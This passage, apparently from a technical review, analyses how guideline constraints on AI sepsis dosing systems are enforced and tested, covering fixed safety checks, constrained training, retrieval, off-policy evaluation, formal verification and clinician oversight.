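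Other rewards can also outweigh the guideline penalty in the final stage. Survival adds 15 points, death subtracts 15, and a violation subtracts 10. The total can't fall below −20, so a violation lowers it by only 5 points if the patient dies, ignoring the smaller rewards at each step.

On 725 test stays, the results were:

| | Clinicians | Qwen3-4B before training | o3 with simulator and rules | SepsisAgent |
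|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline adherence | 94.76% | 78.00% | 96.91% | 97.95% |
| Extreme underdosing | 0.35% | 0.62% | 0.09% | 0.08% |
| Extreme overdosing | 0.19% | 2.13% | 0.24% | 0.14% |

The adherence score measures whether each of SepsisAgent's recommendations satisfies the 2021 guideline constraints. Training penalised violations of the same constraints, so a high score is partly a sign that the training worked. It doesn't show that SepsisAgent would follow guideline recommendations outside that short list.

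The two measures of unsafe actions were not used in training, which makes them more independent, but they are very narrow. Extreme underdosing requires a mean arterial pressure below 55 mmHg, no vasopressor, and little or no fluid. Extreme overdosing requires a pressure above 95 mmHg and a vasopressor dose above the "high" level. No treatment counts as unsafe at pressures from 55 to 95 mmHg. The example patient, at 58 mmHg, could have norepinephrine increased from 0.30 to 0.90 µg/kg/min or stopped, and neither change would count as unsafe.

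The rates in the table are also shares of decisions, so the share of patients affected can be higher. Four human experts validated the failures in a separate sample of 241 stays. SepsisAgent overdosed in two of those stays (0.8%), while three general-purpose models with the same simulator overdosed in 7.1% to 10.3%.

One experiment suggests how much guideline text in a prompt can help. Wu, Yan and colleagues tested three general-purpose models in the simulator, first without a short set of guideline rules and then with it. Adding the rules raised o3's adherence from 92.08% to 96.91% and cut its extreme overdosing from 1.72% to 0.24%. GPT-4.1-mini's adherence rose from 84.05% to 94.00%. Even with a few short rules always in the prompt, all three models departed from the guideline in 3% to 6% of decisions, and a retrieval system would also have to find the rules first.

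The five rules also lose some of the guideline's meaning. The suggested minimum of 30 mL/kg of fluid in the first three hours became "at least low-level" fluid. The prompt defines septic shock as being on a vasopressor with a pressure below 65 mmHg and a lactate above 2 mmol/L. A patient whose pressure is 66 mmHg on norepinephrine doesn't meet that definition, although the pressure might collapse without the drug. The pressure target rule applies only to patients in septic shock, so it would stop applying as soon as the treatment worked.

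The simulator's predictions also warrant caution. In a published example, a 76-year-old man had a pressure of 70 mmHg and a slightly raised lactate. The simulator predicted that over the next four hours he would produce 56 mL of urine with low fluid, 1,719 mL with medium fluid and 679 mL with very high fluid. SepsisAgent chose very high fluid, citing the predicted fall in lactate. The simulated patient's next blood test included a liver enzyme level of −10.7, which is impossible. The choice still satisfied the fluid rule, because that rule sets only a minimum.

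### Value-guided selection

The second system uses no guideline text. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, trained a language model to predict clinicians' decisions in MIMIC-III records. For each patient state, the model assigns an exact probability to each of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor levels. The system draws eight candidates from those probabilities. A separate numerical model, trained offline on patient outcomes, estimates each candidate's value twice. The system discards candidates whose two estimates differ too much, then picks the remaining candidate with the highest value.

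Drawing candidates from a model of clinicians' behaviour limits how far the policy can stray. If the candidate with the best rank has probability $p$, the system chooses it with probability

$$1-(1-p)^8$$

If the numerical model ranks a treatment first, the system recommends it 57% of the time when the language model gives it a probability of 10%, and about 8% of the time when that probability is 1%. If the numerical model overrates a rare high dose, the system can therefore recommend it up to eight times as often as the language model alone would.

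Discarding candidates with conflicting estimates helps against such errors, but it isn't a safety limit. If all eight candidates fail the test, the system chooses among them anyway. Both estimates can also be wrong in the same direction.

On 500 test patients, the policy's estimated value was 0.881, compared with 0.667 for clinicians, on a survival-based scale from −1 to 1. The difference was 0.214 (95% confidence interval 0.091–0.300). Among 571 patients at a hospital in Beijing, the difference was 0.058, and its confidence interval included zero. Pei and colleagues warn that these estimates depend heavily on a few records. Replacing the language model with a numerical one gave similar gains, so they attribute the improvement to the selection step.

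They report no rate of unsafe actions or guideline adherence score in their main results. They describe how the policy's vasopressor and fluid use varied with blood pressure and lactate, but state that they did not evaluate those patterns against guidelines.

A second language model explains each recommendation after the system has chosen it, so a persuasive explanation can't change the treatment. Pei and colleagues state clearly that the explanation doesn't describe how the system made its choice. Retrieval systems can also separate the explanation from the choice, but less openly. If a system chooses a dose first and then searches for a supporting passage, the citation may be accurate and relevant without having influenced the dose.

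### What a fixed check adds

Retrieval still has advantages over fixed rules and constrained training. It can use an updated guideline as soon as someone indexes it. It can show the clinician the passage it relied on, which the clinician can compare with the recommendation in seconds. It can also cover cases too rare for anyone to have written a rule. For example, the antibiotic linezolid can strengthen norepinephrine's effect on blood pressure. A filter with a dozen rules may well omit that interaction, but a search of linezolid's label could find it.

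None of this gives a guarantee for each decision, because a language model can misread any passage, even one it has read correctly before. A deterministic check on the model's output can provide one, as in *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026). Its language model learned to imitate a reinforcement learning policy for insulin and had fewer catastrophic failures than that policy in simulated patients. Every recommendation passes through a fixed safety layer with limits for the individual patient, so the language model never controls the pump directly.

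The check has to use limits that clinicians approved. If the language model supplies the limit, the code guarantees only that the dose obeys whatever number the model returned. One solution is to let retrieval tighten an approved limit but never loosen it:

$$L=\min(L_{\text{retrieved}},\,L_{\text{approved}})$$

Suppose clinicians approve a maximum of 80 µg/min for norepinephrine. If the model correctly retrieves the protocol's limit of 40, the check blocks the proposed dose of 72. If it misreads the limit as 400, the approved maximum of 80 applies instead. The check then allows the dose of 72, but it blocks any dose above 80 regardless of what limit the model retrieves.

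Reading the limit as too low is also dangerous. If the model returns a limit of 4 µg/min instead of 40, a filter that clips the dose would cut the example patient's infusion from 24 to 4 µg/min at a blood pressure of 58 mmHg. The system therefore needs the earlier rule against lowering the dose at such pressures. When that rule conflicts with the retrieved limit, the system should make no recommendation and show the clinician both.

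### When the guideline changes

The current edition of the sepsis guideline appeared online on 23 March 2026, according to HealthDay. It has 129 statements. CHEST Physician reports that 44 are recommendations carried forward from the 2021 edition and 46 address new questions, so the other 39 are presumably revisions.

The new edition's lower pressure range for older patients directly affects dosing. The 2021 edition recommended an initial target of 65 mmHg for adults on vasopressors, without a separate range for older patients. Suppose a hospital wrote a rule based on the 2021 edition against reducing the norepinephrine dose while the pressure is below 65 mmHg. For a 70-year-old at 62 mmHg, the rule now blocks a reduction that the new edition would allow.

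| Approach | What the hospital or developer changes | What needs retesting |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | The threshold, with a new condition on age | Cases around the threshold, and conflicts with other rules |
| Constrained training | The cost function, followed by retraining | The whole policy |
| Retrieval | The indexed documents | Search results and verdicts on a standard set of patients |

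With a fixed limit, the change is one line of code. Developers can test it on patients aged 64 and 65 at 62 mmHg, on a 65-year-old at 59 mmHg and on a patient with no recorded age. They should also run the new rule on past records to see which decisions change. Approval by the hospital's clinicians will probably take longer than the programming.

Constrained training requires more work, because developers have to recalculate the costs in the records, which is quick, then retrain and re-evaluate the policy. Changing the budget isn't enough, since it sets how much violation is acceptable and the revision changes what counts as a violation. The records may also contain few older patients whom clinicians deliberately kept at 60–65 mmHg, and retraining can't supply the missing evidence.

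A new budget may be enough when only the strength of a recommendation changes. Guideline Central (2026) shows that the panel now "suggests" norepinephrine as the first vasopressor, where it used to "recommend" it. Starting with another drug is still a departure from the guideline, but more departures may be justified. A budget-conditioned policy could use the higher budget without retraining. A filter would correspondingly prompt the clinician for a reason instead of blocking the other drug.

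Replacing a document in a retrieval index may take minutes, but if the 2021 edition also stays in the index, its pressure recommendation will match many queries about as well as the new one. Recent summaries can also mislead. ICU Management & Practice (2026) gives the new edition's pressure target as at least 65 mmHg, and its key points omit the lower range for older patients. It also describes fluid resuscitation as no longer a fixed volume, although the guideline still suggests at least 30 mL/kg. A search that favours recent documents would treat that summary as current.

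The language model may also have learned the old target during training. In SepsisAgent, the 2021 rules are in the prompt, in the reasoning that the model imitated and in the penalties that shaped its policy, so editing the prompt would leave the other two unchanged. Developers should therefore test any updated system on patients for whom the two editions give different answers, such as the 70-year-old at 62 mmHg.

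Some revisions don't appear in the wording. Guideline Central marks the recommendation to add epinephrine as "downgraded", but both editions use the verb "suggest", so presumably the certainty of the evidence fell. A retrieval system can account for that change only if the index stores each recommendation's grade with its text.

Hospitals can also use retrieval to help revise fixed rules, and its mistakes are easier to catch there. When a new edition of the guideline appears, a language model can compare it with the recorded source of each rule and list the rules that may need changing. Clinicians then check the list against the guideline and approve each edit before it affects a patient. They also have to look for relevant recommendations that the model missed.

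## Testing whether the constraints hold

A rule that matches the guideline can still fail in the finished system because of a coding error, a badly estimated constraint cost or a misread passage. Developers can check for these failures before the system advises on any patient. Tests of the dose itself are reliable, but tests of the patient's condition are less so because they depend on predicting how the patient would have responded to a different treatment.

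### Replaying recorded states

The easiest test is to run the system on recorded patient states and count the outputs that break a rule. For an action constraint, such as a norepinephrine cap of 0.5 µg/kg/min, this shows conclusively whether the system complies in those states, since each output either exceeds the cap or doesn't. If the policy chooses among doses at random, the test should check every dose with a nonzero probability. A separately written program should count the violations, because a check that reuses the filter's code would repeat any error in how the filter encodes the rule.

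For states outside the test, replay gives only statistical evidence. If $n$ independent decisions contain no violation, the rule of three puts the true violation rate below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. A rate of $p$ produces no violations with probability $(1-p)^n$, which equals 5% when

$$n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

No violations in 3,000 decisions therefore puts the rate under about 0.1%.

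The bound is looser when the decisions are not independent. Suppose the 3,000 decisions come from 150 patients. A wrong weight in one patient's record affects all 20 of that patient's decisions, so for faults of this kind the test covers only 150 independent cases, and the bound rises to 2%. The count should also exclude decisions to which the rule doesn't apply. If only 60 of the 3,000 decisions increased norepinephrine, finding no violations of the rule that an increase should come with vasopressin is still compatible with a violation rate of nearly 5%.

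Replay provides little evidence about whether a policy meets state constraints. Suppose the example patient's doctor raised norepinephrine from 0.30 to 0.35 µg/kg/min and the pressure rose from 58 to 63 mmHg. In replay, the policy proposes 0.90, but the record doesn't contain the pressure that would have followed that dose. The next decision starts from the doctor's 0.35, so replay never tests how the policy would behave after its own dose of 0.90.

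### Proof in a finite model

Formal verification can check every course of treatment that a policy might produce, provided that a finite model represents the patient. The program COOL-MC does this for policies learned through reinforcement learning. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies it to ICU-Sepsis, the simulated environment that Zhang and Mi also used.

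The model has 716 clinical states, each a cluster of similar patient conditions in MIMIC-III, and one starting state from which new patients enter the clusters. The 25 treatments combine five fluid levels with five vasopressor levels. For each state and treatment, the model gives the probability of every possible next state, including survival and death. A trained policy picks one treatment per state, which turns the model into a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities. A model checker can then calculate the exact probability of any event in that chain.

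Gross illustrates the format with a tiny model. From the first state, treatment A leads to survival with probability 0.3 and to a second state with probability 0.7. Treatment B leads to the second state with probability 0.4 and to death with probability 0.6. From the second state, 80% of patients survive. The probability of survival is

$$0.3+0.7\times0.8=0.86$$

under treatment A and $0.4\times0.8=0.32$ under treatment B. No policy can do better than 86% or worse than 32%, and the checker proves this without simulating any patients.

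In the full sepsis model, survival ranges from 63.3% under the worst policy to 87.51% under the best. Developers can use similar calculations to check whether a budget is achievable before training. Even under the policy that best avoids low blood pressure, 52.74% of patients at some point enter a state whose mean blood pressure is in the lowest quarter, presumably including some who arrive in one. If a developer allowed only 10% of patients to enter such a state, no policy could comply, and a Lagrangian learner would keep raising its penalty without meeting the budget.

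The policy that Gross trained reached 87.51% survival, the maximum possible in the model. This is unsurprising because the policy first learned to imitate an optimal policy that the model checker had computed. During further training, a filter replaced every treatment that didn't maximize survival in the model with one that did. The filter didn't enforce any guideline rules, so the result doesn't show that the policy complies with a guideline.

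The more useful finding is that the policy usually relies most on the fluid given in the previous four hours. Gross removed one input at a time and recalculated survival, then shuffled each input's values to see whether the chosen treatment changed. Both tests pointed to this input, which was the most important in 93.4% of states. The policy may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. That could fail for a patient who received unrecorded fluid in an ambulance. However, because there are only 716 distinct sets of input values, the network may also use the fluid dose partly to identify which cluster the patient's state belongs to.

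COOL-MC can also check guideline rules directly. Gross suggests asking how likely a policy is to withhold vasopressors from a patient with low blood pressure. In temporal logic, the query is

$$P_{=?}\big[\,F\,(\text{low pressure}\wedge\text{no vasopressor})\,\big]$$

where $F$ again means "eventually". A developer could require the answer to be zero.

An answer of zero would prove something only about the model. The example patient has a pressure of 58 mmHg, but in the model the policy receives the average values of the nearest cluster, which may have a pressure of 63. The transition probabilities are also estimates. If the 80% survival in the tiny example came from 16 of 20 patients surviving, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%, and the "exact" answer of 86% could be anywhere from 69% to 96%.

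The ICU-Sepsis model is based on records from 2001 to 2012, so it reflects older treatment practices. Gross repeats its creators' warning against using it to guide medical practice. COOL-MC also requires a fixed list of doses and a policy that depends only on the current state. Rules about sequences of doses therefore require adding an automaton's state to the patient's state, which makes the model larger.

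### Weighting the records

Off-policy evaluation doesn't need a model of the patient. Importance weighting, a common version of it, uses the outcomes of real patients and gives more weight to those whose doctors happened to treat them as the new policy would have. For patient $i$, the weight is

$$w_i=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the new policy gives the recorded treatment and $\pi_b$ is the probability that clinicians give it. With $G_i$ as the patient's total reward, the estimated value of the policy and the effective sample size are

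$$\hat V=\frac{\sum_i w_iG_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted patients that would give an equally precise estimate. If nine of ten patients have a weight of 1 and the other has a weight of 11, the effective sample size is only about 3.

Suppose the records contain 1,000 patients, each with three norepinephrine increases, and clinicians included vasopressin in 20% of increases, independently each time. A policy constrained to include it every time matches the records of $0.2^3=0.8\%$ of patients, or eight people. Each of them has a weight of 125 and everyone else has a weight of zero, so the effective sample size is 8. If three of the eight died, estimated mortality is 37.5%, and one more death would have made it 50%. A policy that never included vasopressin would match 512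 patients.

The constraint brings the policy closer to the guideline but removes most of the evidence about how well the policy works. This is a general problem with guideline constraints because they change treatment most where clinicians depart from the guideline, and the records contain few examples of compliant care in those situations.

Developers can estimate violations of a state constraint by replacing the reward in the formula with the cost. But even if none of those eight patients had a pressure below 60 mmHg after the increases, the true share of patients whose pressure falls that low could still be as high as 31%. Den Hengst and colleagues reported low effective sample sizes for ventilation, which would weaken a safety estimate in the same way.

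Keeping the policy close to clinicians' practice can make the evaluation more reliable. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with drugs that remove excess fluid from the body. The study used data from 36,570 hospital stays and grouped patients' conditions into 60 states. Its policy leaves the decision to clinicians in 36 states, where the two treatment options had similar estimated outcomes. It recommends what most clinicians already did in another 22 states and departs from the majority in the remaining two.

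For patients who passed through those two states, estimated mortality was 2.2% under the policy and 3.8% under clinicians, a difference of 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.4–2.7). Lee and colleagues also applied the estimator to the clinicians' behaviour and got the true mortality of 6.2%. This check can reveal a problem with the estimator but doesn't show that its estimate for a different policy is right.

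A policy that cautiously leaves some decisions to clinicians may not satisfy a guideline constraint. If clinicians rarely follow the guideline's recommendation in those decisions, the policy will rarely follow it either.

Different estimators can also lead to different conclusions from the same data. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) introduces LURE, an estimator that allows for treatments hidden from the records, and compares it with another estimator, DRL, on MIMIC-III sepsis data. The estimates concern organ failure, so lower is better:

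| Policy | DRL estimate (95% interval) | LURE estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Always give intravenous fluid | 66.29 (63.78–68.79) | 62.10 (60.16–64.04) |
| Never give intravenous fluid | 67.15 (62.42–71.88) | 68.63 (67.03–70.22) |

A developer using DRL would conclude that the data can't distinguish giving fluid to everyone from giving it to nobody, while the same developer using LURE would conclude that fluid clearly helps. The true values are unknown, so the comparison can't show which conclusion is correct. In a thesis on vasopressor management, Chun (2026) likewise found that estimates varied substantially and that the methods' confidence intervals overlapped.

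*Position* (2024), a critique of reinforcement learning for treatment decisions, notes that published studies use different estimators, with no shared standard. A developer who tries several and reports the most favourable result will overstate the policy's value. Choosing the estimator and the minimum effective sample size before seeing any results would prevent this.

Measures of agreement with clinicians have a different weakness. When doctors and a family decide to stop life-prolonging treatment, the record shows norepinephrine falling while blood pressure is low. A policy that copies this pattern for a patient who should receive full treatment will look accurate. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) calls this failure toxic mimicry and argues that standard error measures don't detect it. Replaying the earlier rule against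 lowering the dose when blood pressure is below 60 mmHg would flag such decisions, but someone would have to separate palliative care patients from the others.

### What a simulated trial revealed about fixed windows

In a simulator, researchers can run the policy and compare the result with what off-policy evaluation predicted. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) uses this comparison to test the common practice of dividing records into fixed time windows.

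Frost and colleagues first measured how time windows distort real records, using data from 12,238 MIMIC-IV patients on insulin infusions. Suppose a patient's glucose is high at 10:10 and a nurse raises the insulin rate at 10:24. With four-hour windows, both events fall between 8:00 and 12:00. To keep later information out of a decision, the recommended method matches each window's treatment with measurements from the window before. The increase then appears to respond to readings taken between 4:00 and 8:00, and the high reading appears to be its result. They found that windows reversed the apparent order of more than 70% of such pairs of events.

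The researchers used 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes from a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies. They changed the simulator so that decisions came at random intervals of 10 minutes to two hours. A competent but imperfect policy treated the virtual patients to generate the training data. The researchers trained three offline algorithms, including conservative Q-learning, on the original data and on versions divided into 10-minute steps, two-hour windows or four-hour windows. They ran each combination of algorithm and dataset 50 times and tested the resulting policies on virtual patients kept out of training.

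All the policies trained on four-hour windows did worse than the policy that had generated the data, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original timing. Fitted Q-evaluation predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the policies achieved on data divided into longer windows, so it didn't reveal the problem. Its predictions were reasonably accurate on data with the original timing.

The experiment may exaggerate the effect for other drugs. Decisions in the simulator were never more than two hours apart, so every four-hour window mixed at least two of them. Their timing was also random, whereas doctors intervene sooner when a patient deteriorates. But doctors also adjust norepinephrine several times in four hours when a patient is unstable, so the same distortion could easily affect sepsis policies. Much of the favourable evidence for constrained sepsis policies, including OGSRL,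 comes from studies that used four-hour windows for both training and testing, so it can't show whether the windows caused an error.

### Violations between two decisions

Fixed windows can also hide violations. Suppose the example patient's pressure is 65 mmHg for most of a four-hour window but drops to 48 for 40 minutes. The average is about 62, which satisfies the minimum of 60. Checking only the pressure at each decision could miss the drop too.

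*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) presents a test environment that can predict a patient's state between treatment decisions. A neural network takes the patient's starting state, the treatment and the elapsed time as inputs, so a developer can get a prediction for 10 minutes later as easily as for four hours later. The network combines simplified physiological equations with corrections learned from patient records.

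MedGym has a sepsis version built from MIMIC-III and a version for acute low blood pressure built from synthetic data. It reports the effect of treatment separately from safety, so readers can see when a policy with a high reward has unsafe periods. In the sepsis version, the reward reflects organ failure and penalises vasopressor use, while the safety measure is the lactate level over the whole course.

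MedGym's predictions need caution because Wang and colleagues train each patient-specific model on that patient's record alone. If a patient never received more than 0.35 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine, the model's prediction for 0.90 µg/kg/min depends on simplified equations and extrapolation. MedGym can show that a policy is unsafe between decisions in a plausible model, but finding no violations is weaker evidence that the policy is safe for real patients.

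The same group has also proposed a way to prevent such violations. In *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) let the policy choose both the treatment and the time until the next check. The requirement covers the whole course:

$$\Pr\{\text{the patient's state is safe at every time from } 0 \text{ to } T\}\ge 1-\alpha$$

They prove that a strict enough condition at each check can guarantee this. Suppose the pressure almost never falls by more than 3 mmHg in 10 minutes (an invented figure). A patient who must stay at 60 or above until the next check needs a pressure of at least 66 now if that check is in 20 minutes, and at least 69 if it is in 30. A check in 40 minutes would require 72, which exceeds the upper limit of 70 in the earlier pressure rule, so the system has to schedule the check sooner. Four-hour intervals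 would require 132.

This is a high-probability guarantee about the patient's condition, which an action filter can't provide. It depends on how well the data show how fast patients deteriorate. It can't hold for someone who starts outside the safe range, as the example patient does at 58 mmHg. For such patients, a developer would need a different requirement, such as reaching 60 mmHg within an hour.

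Wang and colleagues report that letting the policy choose when to make checks improved both safety and treatment effectiveness compared with equally spaced checks. A hospital could benefit only if staff were available at the times the policy chose.

### Scenarios written by experts

A policy can perform well on average and still handle a rare, dangerous situation badly. Safety engineers therefore start from the harm and work backwards to the decisions that could cause it. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applies this method to the AI Clinician, a sepsis policy that Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018.

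Clinicians on the team considered how each of the two treatments could be too low or too high, and defined four unsafe decisions. Two of them use central venous pressure (CVP), the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to fluid volume. The team then counted how often each situation occurred in 984,269 decision points from MIMIC-III and how often the treating clinicians made the unsafe decision:

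| Unsafe decision | Situation | Decision points | Unsafe choices by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and at most 20 mL/h of fluid | Mean arterial pressure below 55 mmHg | 29,089 | 54% |
| Vasopressor above 0.65 µg/kg/min | Mean arterial pressure above 95 mmHg | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid | Mean arterial pressure at most 55 mmHg, CVP at most 5 mmHg | 661 | 54% |
| Fluid above 240 mL/h | Mean arterial pressure at least 75 mmHg, CVP at least 15 mmHg, more than 10 L of accumulated fluid | 9,409 | 37% |

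The AI Clinician made fewer unsafe decisions than clinicians in three of the situations. In the third row of the table, the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers then retrained the policy with a penalty of 30 points for each unsafe decision, an amount they found by trial and error. The totals across all four situations were:

| | Unsafe decisions | Share of all decision points |
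|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.18% |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.04% |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.92% |

Festor and colleagues emphasise that the retrained policy made 12% fewer unsafe decisions than clinicians. But retraining removed fewer than 6% of the original policy's unsafe decisions, and the count comes from the training data. All four rules depend only on recorded measurements and the proposed treatment, so an action filter could have reduced the count to zero. The experiment is good evidence that a fixed penalty is a weak way to enforce rules that a filter can check.

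The comparison with clinicians is also less favourable to the policy than it looks. Clinicians who left low pressure untreated tended to do so in patients with less organ failure and lower lactate, so they may have judged that these patients were coping. Festor and colleagues tried to exclude patients whose treatment had been withdrawn, but acknowledge that some remained. They also note that doctors sometimes raise blood pressure deliberately, for example after certain brain haemorrhages. Some of the clinicians' "unsafe" decisions were therefore probably correct. The study's statistical test also treats each decision as independent, even though many presumably came from the same patients.

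Rare situations are hard to test even in a large database. If a policy made no mistakes in the 661 cases of low pressure and low CVP, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.5% by the rule of three, or higher if a few patients contributed most of the cases.

The scenarios also cover few of the ways a dose can be wrong. The first two rows of the table closely resemble SepsisAgent's two measures of unsafe actions, so tripling the example patient's dose would again count as safe. None of the four scenarios covers abrupt dose changes.

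The method's main strength is that every rule is tied to a stated harm. Festor and colleagues describe the process as iterative and expect to add hazards, such as giving rapid fluid to a patient with heart failure. For a guideline constraint, a developer could add each patient for whom the rule and an earlier draft gave different results, such as the 70-year-old at 62 mmHg.

### Do clinicians catch unsafe recommendations?

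Most dosing systems would advise a doctor, who could reject a bad dose. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) tested this safeguard in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, using a simulated intensive-care room with a mannequin, a monitor and a paper chart. Nineteen physicians wore glasses that recorded where they looked. In each case, they chose a fluid rate and a norepinephrine dose, saw a recommendation designed to be safe or unsafe, and then confirmed or changed their choice. Four kinds of explanation appeared alongside the recommendation.

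Physicians looked at the screen more when the recommendation was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. Each explanation averaged 94 fixations with unsafe recommendations and 75 with safe ones, but the study was too small to confirm this difference. Physicians rated the explanations as useful overall (3.2 out of 4), but their ratings of each type didn't correlate with how much they looked at it. Explanations are therefore a doubtful safeguard against unsafe recommendations.

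The final doses suggest that physicians resisted unsafe vasopressor advice. Their prescriptions differed from the recommendation by an average of 0.30 µg/kg/min when it was unsafe and 0.04 µg/kg/min when it was safe. For fluid, the average difference was 155 mL/h for unsafe recommendations and 171 mL/h for safe ones, so physicians ended up about equally close to both. These differences don't measure how often physicians followed unsafe advice, because they also depend on how far the recommendation was from the physician's first choice. Physicians disagreed widely about fluid before they saw any recommendation, which may have made an unsafe rate harder to recognise.

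The conditions probably favoured detection. Physicians spent about five minutes on each case and chose a dose before they saw the advice. On a busy ward, a doctor might see the recommendation first and use it as a starting point. The override rates for infusion pumps suggest a further risk, since staff who receive many warnings learn to dismiss them. A hospital should therefore treat clinicians as an additional safeguard and shouldn't relax a fixed limit just because a doctor will see the dose.

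### Prospective evidence

Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare, published between 2016 and 2026. Only three had tested a policy prospectively, meaning on patients treated after the study began. Two used simulated environments, and the other 45 relied entirely on past records.

The three human studies concerned blood sugar control in type 2 diabetes, deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, and a digital treatment for incontinence after prostate surgery. Only the diabetes study involved drug dosing, and its title calls it a proof-of-concept trial. It shows that a learned dosing policy can be tested prospectively, but it can't show whether guideline constraints would hold in septic shock. The studies behind the constrained dosing policies, from Jia and colleagues' penalty to Zhang and Mi's filter, tested them only on past records or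 simulated patients. The review covers a limited set of studies, so it may have missed a trial of a constrained policy.

A hospital could begin with a silent trial, in which the system receives live data but nobody sees its recommendations. This would test the action constraints under real conditions, including missing measurements, incorrect patient weights and delayed chart entries. It would also show how often the rules leave no permitted dose. It couldn't test the state constraints, because patients would still receive the doses their doctors chose.

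Testing the constraints would require a trial in which doctors see the recommendations and can act on them, with limits on the dose and a plan for stopping early. Even then, rare harms would be hard to rule out. If none of the first 300 patients had a serious violation, the true rate could still be about 1%.
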